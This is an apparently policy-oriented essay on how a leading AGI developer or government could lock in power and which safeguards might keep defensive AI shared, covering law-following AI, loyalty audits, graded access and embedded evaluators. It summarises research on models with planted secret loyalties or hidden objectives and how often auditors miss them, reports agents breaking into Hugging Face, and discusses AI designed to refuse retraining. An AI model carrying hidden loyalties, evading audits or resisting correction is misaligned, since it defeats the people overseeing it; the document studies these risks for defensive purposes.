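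Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions change because their members die, lose interest or disagree about what the founders meant. An AI-run institution could store exact copies of its instructions, compare the copies to correct errors, and consult preserved versions of its original AI systems when a rule was unclear. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, very little on Earth could remove it.

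This argument concerns what is possible, and it depends on AI systems that reliably keep the goals people give them. With such systems, the leader could make a far more credible promise than any government can make today. A new president may disregard a predecessor's promise, but an AI system that controlled part of the world's computing power could transfer that share to the rival on the agreed date, whoever was in office.

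A more modest design would leave the leader in charge but train all its AI workers to refuse any order that broke the agreement, including an order to retrain them. This is similar to law-following AI, with a treaty in place of the law. It would restore some of the protection that people now get from soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. If the leader wanted to attack its rival, it might find that no AI capable of planning the attack would help.

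The rival would still have to know that the system was honest. It would want to inspect the training data, watch the training and test the result, perhaps with the help of AI verifiers. It would have to do this before the leader pulled ahead, because afterwards the leader might be able to give the system a secret loyalty that the rival's weaker tools couldn't detect. But the leader may refuse such a thorough inspection, since it could teach the rival how to build the same AI.

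The rival also has to consider who can retrain the system. Suppose the leader owns the data center and has an older copy of the model that was never trained to uphold the treaty. The leader could switch off the system that upholds the treaty and use the older copy to build a replacement. To prevent this, the treaty would have to cover all the leader's chips, models and backups, and someone would have to guard them.

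Suppose the rival is 90% sure that the system has no secret loyalty. If that is true, the rival is 90% sure that the leader can't retrain it, and if that is also true, 90% sure that the leader can't build another system to overpower it. The chance that all three hold is about 73%, just below the 75% the rival needs. These numbers are invented, but they show why an AI guarantee could be very strong in each respect and still fall short. If each figure were 95%, the combined chance would be almost 86%.

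If nobody could retrain the system, its founders' mistakes could last as long as the institution. They might have written a rule badly or failed to foresee an invention that made it harmful. They could allow changes that both sides approve, but once the leader was much stronger, it might pressure the rival into approving whatever it wanted. Requiring the consent of fifty countries would make this harder, but it would also make honest mistakes harder to fix.

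An AI system strong enough to control the strongest country would itself be a hegemon. It might be a better one than any government, because it would have no interests beyond the agreement. But two governments would have made a nearly permanent decision for billions of people who hadn't agreed to it. It would be wiser to give such a system a few narrow tasks, such as releasing keys or transferring chips on certain dates, than to let it enforce a complete plan for the world.

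### Promises kept and broken

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. By 1989 its white minority government had secretly built six bombs and was working on a seventh. The new president, F. W. de Klerk, had them dismantled, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. He did not tell the public about the bombs until 1993. International inspectors then studied the sites and records and found no sign that the government had kept any bombs.

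De Klerk didn't need anyone to trust a promise, because South Africa had already destroyed its nuclear bombs. This case shows that a government can choose to give up its most powerful weapon without being forced to, and that outsiders can check this fairly well afterwards. But the bombs hadn't given South Africa much power. They couldn't end the sanctions against it or the protests at home, and the war in Angola was winding down. Some people also suspect that de Klerk's government didn't want the coming Black majority government to inherit them. By contrast, a lab or government with far better AI than everyone else would be giving up an advantage in almost everything.

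Governments that take emergency powers make a promise closer to the one an AI leader would make, since they usually say they need the powers only while a danger lasts. During the Second World War, the British Parliament postponed the general election one year at a time. Britain voted in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and Winston Churchill resigned the day he learned he had lost. Other wartime powers lasted longer. The government introduced identity cards in 1939 and required people to carry them until 1952.

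Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was set to expire after four years. By 1937 Hitler had banned every other party, and a parliament of Nazis and their allies renewed the act without difficulty.

Britain and Germany both had a deadline, but Churchill still needed the support of members of Parliament, officials and soldiers who expected an election, while Hitler had removed nearly everyone who might have voted against him. These cases suggest that a deadline works well if it comes before the ruler can choose who votes on it. They don't show what Churchill would have done if he could have governed without anyone's cooperation.

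AI companies have also promised to restrain themselves. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safety measures to levels of AI capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer included the commitment to pause.

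Anthropic explained the change by saying it had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but this hadn't happened (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member preferred more flexible responses to binding the company in advance.

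This is a reasonable argument, and supporters of a strong defensive lead make the same one. Anthropic also announced the change openly instead of quietly ignoring its old policy. But Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that walking back a promise makes people give less weight to the next one, even when there is a strong reason to do it and the promise was never a hard commitment. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

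Anthropic could change the policy by itself, which may be the most important fact for a rival deciding whether to trust a leader. Nobody outside the company could block a change, had to agree to a new version, or held anything Anthropic would forfeit by making one. The leaders of a dominant power could also make a promise sincerely and later come to believe that keeping it would be dangerous.

In other ways the case is weak evidence about a dominant leader. Anthropic dropped its pledge because it had close competitors. A company far ahead of everyone would be under much less competitive pressure and might find a pause easy. But Anthropic also needed the trust of customers, employees and regulators, so breaking its word hurt it. A dominant company might not have to worry about what they thought. Anthropic had also promised only to stop building for a while, which is a much smaller concession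 than handing existing power to a rival.

### Who declares the danger over?

Britain's wartime government had to hold an election soon after Germany surrendered, because everyone could see that the war in Europe was over. Terrorism doesn't end so clearly. Egypt's government declared a state of emergency after President Anwar Sadat's assassination in 1981 and kept renewing it, with terrorism as its main justification. The emergency law expired only in 2012, the year after Egyptians forced Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak, from office.

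Under US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than 45 years. Most of the powers involved are financial sanctions, which are nothing like dictatorship, but the case shows that an expiry date achieves little when the person who holds a power also decides whether the danger continues.

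Dangerous AI may be a permanent threat, since better algorithms keep making hidden projects harder to find. A leader that promised to give up its advantage once nobody else could build dangerous AI might therefore never have to do so. Its analysts could honestly report each year that the danger had grown, and its own monitoring would be the main source of evidence.

Even with good evidence, people would disagree about how much danger is acceptable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar dispute in the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley says each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. He expects opponents of an AI agreement will be able to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement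 can't work. A leader that wanted to stay in charge could make the same argument, since someone can always imagine another secret project.

One solution is for the leader to promise to transfer monitoring to a shared body on a fixed date, whether or not the danger has passed. A permanent threat may require permanent monitoring, but the same country need not always do it. If the leader wanted more time, it would have to persuade governments that would gain from the transfer. Those governments might refuse even when a delay was justified, or the new body might be slow or careless. A leader that took safety seriously might sincerely think these risks too great.

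The transfer should also begin early. In the worked example, the leader could transfer the 40 in four instalments of 10, with the first due before it pulled ahead. If it missed that instalment, the rival would lose 10 but could still resist. The Baruch Plan raised a similar dispute over the order of steps, because it would have required the Soviets to reveal their secrets long before the Americans gave up their bombs. Starting early doesn't solve the whole problem, since the leader could hand over the first instalment and keep the other 30.

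Daley thinks limited monitoring agreements are most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. A country that expects to win permanently has little reason to join, and he warns that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. Governments and companies that don't know who will be ahead in three years have a selfish reason to protect whoever falls behind. They would still need keys, hostages or early transfers to make the eventual winner comply, but they would be more likely to agree to these measures before anyone knew who the winner would be.

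## Which safeguards would keep defensive AI widely shared?

Companies and governments that don't yet know who will lead in AI could agree now on safeguards that would bind the winner. Some would limit what the people who control an AI system can make it do. Others would give more people good systems of their own, which would make those people harder to dominate but would also give more people access to a dangerous technology.

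### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Suppose a president wants the tax agency to audit everyone who gave money to the opposition. American law forbids presidents to request an audit of a particular taxpayer, and a human official might refuse out of conscience or fear of prosecution. An AI agent trained only to obey would have neither reason to refuse, and it could open every case overnight.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse illegal orders, even from the people they work for. The agents would have to obey the most important laws, such as the Constitution and core criminal law, but perhaps not rules about jaywalking. Today's models can read statutes and court decisions with some reliability, so O'Keefe and colleagues think developers could train them to follow ordinary written law.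 Legal scholars used to assume that programmers would have to translate each law into code.

The alternative is what they call an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever its boss would gain more than he risks. They imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. Even if the state can't be sued, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. But if an AI warden did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a person under the relevant law and the medical staff didn't know the note was false. It would be much better if the AI had never forged the note.

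AI agents trained to follow the law would refuse illegal orders from a company leader as well as a president. This safeguard depends on outsiders being able to check the training, and *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for that check before any agent receives government power. A legislature could then bar unverified agents from sensitive jobs, let courts cancel those agents' decisions, or require government computers to use chips that run only certified agents.

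Law-following AI was still at the research stage in 2026. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes their ideas without claiming that they agreed. The appeals court's ruling against Anthropic may also discourage developers, since it treated training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation of the product. Hegseth had demanded only lawful uses, so in theory he should accept a model that refuses only unlawful ones, but he might not want a supplier's model to decide what is lawful. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring developers to train models to refuse unlawful tasks.

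O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection to testing may be that it would slow the government's use of AI. A country that skipped the tests might get ahead. This is a real drawback, but the delay seems acceptable for tax audits and prisons, where waiting a few months is unlikely to be a disaster. It is harder to accept for cyber defense during an attack.

### When the law is unclear or the controller rewrites it

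The president might instead order audits of every organization that "encourages disorder", a category that includes most of his opponents. No law clearly forbids this. The AI agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach an unusual conclusion and act on it in every tax office at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to disregard some accurate predictions, such as that the judge will take a bribe or that the president will issue a pardon. Many rules that bind the executive branch are also unlikely ever to reach a court, so the agent would sometimes have little basis for a prediction.

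The president could also issue his own interpretations of the law, which bind the executive branch, though he usually leaves this to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents that would sometimes refuse to follow these interpretations. If agents must always follow them, the president can authorize his own actions by reinterpreting the law, but letting agents refuse gives some of his authority to whoever trains them. An agent might reasonably accept the president's view on most questions but wait for a court before doing anything hard to undo.

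Giving courts the final say would also concentrate power, though to a lesser degree, because one judge's ruling could change the behavior of every AI agent in the government. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that such cases should first go to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

None of this helps if the controller can change the law. An AI system that faithfully followed German law after the Enabling Act would have helped enforce Hitler's decrees. Davidson and colleagues add that some steps toward a coup may be legal, including training a secret loyalty into a model, so developers would need to forbid them separately. They tentatively suggest a firm rule that autonomous weapons never fire on their own country's citizens. Such a rule would hold even if a captured legislature ordered otherwise, but it would also prevent a decent legislature from changing it for a good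 reason. Someone would also have to choose the rules.

Existing law may also miss harms that only AI can cause. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that large numbers of AI agents could learn to get around rules meant to stop people manipulating financial markets. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to AI. Law-following AI is therefore much better at stopping crude abuses, such as the audit of named donors, than clever ones.

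### Auditing for secret loyalties

A developer could train a model to follow the law except when one particular person wants it broken. An alignment audit investigates whether a model has such a hidden objective.

In July 2025, it emerged that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said this was unintended. That may well be true, but the case shows that a widely used model can favor someone without its users knowing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* warns that researchers have already built simple secret loyalties into models, and that auditors miss them if they can only question the model.

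In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model and asked four teams of people to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the team that failed could only talk to the model. The hidden objective was to get high scores from the training process, so the experiment didn't test whether auditors could detect a model's loyalty to a person.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not accuse either of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and five models is a very small sample.

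A larger test gave worse results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it rarely admitted to. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and it succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the model being audited to continue, raised this to 58%. For the group of models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22%.

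Three attempts with the best tool would have about a 93% chance of finding the behavior if they were independent, but the real chance is lower because the same tool tends to miss the same models. For example, ordinary chat revealed one model's bias against AI regulation in just 1 of 16 attempts, while three other tools each revealed it in 14 or 15. Auditors should use several different tools instead of repeating one.

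It is hard to tell whether real audits would do better or worse. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and a stronger one might find more. But they think their planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that develop more gradually. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the experiment can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that has none.

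Auditors would have a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty if they could see how the company built the model. Davidson and colleagues want them to have the training data, the code and the record of changes to it. They also want different teams to control different stages of training, so that no single team could insert a loyalty unnoticed. After training, the company would calculate a digital fingerprint of the model and store copies in several safe places, which would reveal any later tampering. Companies may object that outside auditors could leak their most valuable secrets. In that case, Davidson and colleagues would accept giving full access to an internal team and less to outsiders, although the internal team would work for the person it might have to accuse.

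Government auditors have a similar conflict of interest. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* argues that the executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favors its developer, but much less to catch one that favors the president. An auditor who answers to the legislature or the courts would be a better choice to check for bias toward the president.

### Selling the models that a company uses itself

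Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. A chief executive would then have trouble keeping a far better AI adviser or hacker to himself, and everyone else would learn how good the company's AI was. She also proposes that models obey the law and not the company, and says that a third party would have to verify compliance with both rules.

The sales rule would have to cover computing power and price as well. Otherwise, a company could run a million copies of a model for its own use, offer the public a thousand at an enormous price, and still technically comply. A regulator might require the company to reserve, say, a fifth of its computing power for outside customers and charge them what it charges its own departments.

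In 2026 the leading companies did the opposite and withheld their strongest hacking models from the public. If Cotra's rule had applied without exceptions, criminals could have bought those models too. This seems to me a decisive objection to selling every model to everyone immediately.

The rule could also make AI development less safe. Competitors could catch up by building on the leader's new model, as Whitfill imagined, and the leader would lose time it might have spent on alignment. And a company that discovered its new model was deceptive would have to choose between selling it anyway and giving up studying it internally. A more workable rule would require the company to tell a regulator about a new internal model at once, let auditors and other overseers use it within weeks, and sell it to the public unless an outside body agreed that selling it was too dangerous. The outside body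 would have considerable power, but the chief executive could no longer keep the model secret simply by calling it dangerous.

### Published rules and several signatures

Publishing the rules for how an AI model should behave, such as OpenAI's model spec or Anthropic's constitution, lets outsiders object to them. If the published rules for a military system put the president's orders above the law, a senator could notice before the army bought the system. Davidson and colleagues think that the public should see at least a redacted version of the rules for military systems, and that several independent parties should see the full text.

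Publishing a model's rules is of limited value without audits, because a company can publish one set of rules and train its model on another. Davidson and colleagues also want companies to report how well their models follow the rules. Dean Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written limits that nobody has the power to enforce. Still, once a company has published its rules, an employee or auditor can accuse it of breaking a specific promise.

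Another proposal, from Davidson and colleagues, is for AI research systems to refuse certain requests until several named people have approved them. These would include requests to train a model without safeguards, or to plant a loyalty in one to test an audit, which researchers sometimes have legitimate reasons to do. Bigger projects would need more signatures, so a small experiment might need two, while one that used a tenth of the company's chips might need five, including an outsider's. The company would also log the work so that someone could check it against each person's job.

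For military systems, Davidson and colleagues suggest either giving each officer control of a small group of robots or requiring several officials to approve orders to a large group. They would also add an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. Approval could take too long during an attack, when soldiers may have only seconds to respond. Officials could therefore approve rules for missile defense in advance but still have to approve each deployment inside the country separately, since those deployments are rarely so urgent.

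Requiring several signatures stops one person from acting alone, but a chief executive who can dismiss the signatories may soon replace them with loyal ones. The people who approve a request need to owe their jobs to different institutions, as do the people who hold the keys to an AI verifier. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought that existing safeguards would be too easy to get around, and that companies and governments had no robust measures to keep power divided.

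### Evaluators who work inside the company

Someone has to be on site to notice that a company is using a secret model or skipping an approval. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for embedded third-party evaluators at AI companies, and Anthropic committed to having them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment.

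An evaluator embedded in a company could see internal models while researchers were still using them, perhaps months before a government agency that tests models ahead of release would hear of them. This might be the best available way to notice that one company was pulling far ahead. It could also have revealed OpenAI's trouble controlling its agents before they broke into Hugging Face, although the company's own staff didn't prevent the break-in.

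The value of the pledges depends partly on who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether they can go anywhere and read anything. It depends most on whether they can report a problem without permission, because an evaluator who has to ask the chief executive before calling a regulator has little more independence than an employee.

Both pledges are voluntary, so a company could end the arrangement just when the evaluators had found something important. Anthropic was able to drop its commitment to pause in much the same way. Expelling the evaluators would at least warn everyone else, if the public knew they were supposed to be there. A law could go further by giving them a right to stay and a duty to report to legislators from every major party. It would need rules for classified work, because a president cooperating with the company could otherwise use secrecy to silence them.

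### Giving defenders access first

Anthropic and OpenAI already let trusted defenders use the companies' hacking tools before other people can. This is graded access, a compromise between secrecy and immediate public release.

Davidson and colleagues would treat each kind of ability differently:

- People who protect critical systems would get hacking tools first, and others would follow once the most important repairs were done.
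- Very good strategic advice would normally be available to everyone. If that proved too dangerous, company employees and directors, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments would still get it.
- Employees on several teams and outside auditors would share the best AI research systems, so that no small group could create a loyalty the others couldn't detect.
- Few people would have AI that designs weapons, but several government bodies would supervise it.

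Defenders can also abuse their access. A programmer who finds a flaw in a power company's software could keep it for later use instead of repairing it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several people to watch this work. They would also exclude a company's executives from the first group given access, because a chief executive who could hack his own company's security might be able to insert a secret loyalty.

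Someone still has to decide who counts as a defender. The company could favor its partners, and the president could leave out cities that the opposition governs. Automatic deadlines for widening access would reduce this power. For example, hospitals and banks might get a new model on the first day, any registered security company after 30 days, and individual researchers after 90. Anyone who wanted a longer delay would have to persuade an independent body. A model that threatened power grids would need longer deadlines than one that threatened web browsers.

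### Allies, public computers and open tools

Other countries have even less influence over an American company's decisions. The United States could offer them defensive AI through a hosted service, which keeps the model on American computers. This makes theft less likely and lets the company watch for misuse, but Washington can cut off the service at any time. Its export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 cut off access within hours. An ally could rely more safely on a copy in its own data center, but each copy would be another target for theft.

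Agreements between allies to share a technology can be fragile, as the wartime atomic project shows. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States, Britain and Canada managed the work through a joint committee. Congress ended most of this cooperation in 1946, and Britain built its own bomb. Allies who share defensive AI today might want the right to keep using the systems they already have, even if relations get worse.

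By late 2026, some allied organizations had access through Project Glasswing, but there was no general right to it. Smaller states could improve their position by buying from companies in several countries or pooling their money to negotiate as a group. The main danger is that an allied government would also control the AI it receives. AI that finds foreign spies for a friendly autocrat may also find his critics, and it could make him much harder to remove. Allies should therefore get help with software repairs and vaccines much more readily than help with surveillance.

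Governments could also build public data centers for universities, auditors, courts and small organizations. Three companies control most of the world's AI computing, so an auditor may have to rent chips from a company with a stake in the audit's result. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 that gives researchers computing time, some of it from private companies, but the amount is tiny compared with what the leading developers have. Public chips would also be of limited use without access to good models. And a president might take control of a public data center more easily than a private one, which is a reason to spread the capacity across several countries and put it under boards that the president can't appoint alone.

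A final way to share defensive AI is to give away narrow tools. A program that rewrites old software in a safer programming language, or one that screens DNA orders, can protect a small country or company without making it dependent on anyone. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, investigating agent and test framework, so other researchers can work on finding hidden behaviors without Anthropic's permission. Once people have downloaded an open tool, even a lab or government that later turns hostile cannot take it away.

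Releasing defensive tools widely also calls for caution, because a mistaken release cannot be undone. A program that finds flaws in old software would help criminals attack hospitals before most of them had installed the repairs. Narrow tools may also be far weaker than the best general model, so they could protect people from ordinary criminals but be useless against a company with a very large lead in AI.

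### How many people should have it?

These proposals conflict. Each new holder of a dangerous system might misuse it or let someone steal it, while every restriction on access requires someone to decide who can be trusted. I don't think any arrangement avoids this tradeoff, but some are much better than others.

Suppose again that each holder has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster. The total yearly risk is about 1% with ten holders and about 63% with a thousand. The first few additional holders may provide most of the protection against a single dominant controller, because each can check the others' claims and warn the public. Expanding from ten holders to a thousand adds much less protection and far more risk.

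This favors sharing the most dangerous systems with a handful of institutions, and nearly everything else with everyone. But the ten holders have to be independent. Ten agencies under one president might act as a single holder when the president wanted something badly enough, and thieves would still have ten targets. A court, an opposition party, a rival company and two foreign governments would be a much better group, though they would find it harder to agree.

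Ball draws on American history to reach a similar position. He says the country's founders set ambitious people and institutions against one another so that none could dominate, rather than trying to scatter power as widely as possible. He thinks collective action against the worst dangers should be as narrow as possible, and that people should have broad control over their own tools. He would also require that an AI system's high-stakes actions be traceable to a responsible person or organization, while letting people use AI anonymously in many other settings. His position puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, though it doesn't settle which systems are too dangerous to share.

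### Which safeguards have to come first?

Davidson and colleagues think safeguards would help, even though they accept that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. One reason is that many leaders who would never plan a coup might take an easy opportunity. Some safeguards are also hard for one person to remove. A president can't rewrite a company's terms of service alone, and legislators who already use a model will complain if they lose it.

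Any safeguard that needs the leader's cooperation should be in place before a large lead appears. Loyalty audits are especially urgent, because auditors who start after the company is far ahead may miss a loyalty that began several model generations earlier. Work on allied and public data centers also has to start early, because they take years to build. Governments can keep releasing open tools after a lead appears, and can adjust the rules for graded access with each new model.

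The ratings below are rough judgments of how much each safeguard would help if it worked as intended. The hardest case is a company leader and a head of government acting together.

| Safeguard | Against a company leader | Against a head of government | Against both together | Needed before a large lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Strong | Moderate, since he may change the law | Weak unless outsiders check the training | Yes |
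| Loyalty audits | Moderate | Weak if he controls the auditors | Moderate if auditors answer to others | Yes |
| Sale of internal models | Strong | Moderate | Weak, since he can exempt the company | Yes |
| Published rules | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Preferably |
| Approval by several people | Moderate | Moderate | Weak unless some are outsiders | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Strong if they can report freely | Weak | Moderate if the legislature protects them | Yes |
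| Defenders-first access | Moderate | Weak if he picks the defenders | Weak | For each dangerous model |
| Access for allies | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate if allies hold their own copies | Yes |
| Public computing capacity | Moderate | Weak if he controls it | Moderate if spread across countries | Yes |
| Open defensive tools | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Helpful early, but can continue |
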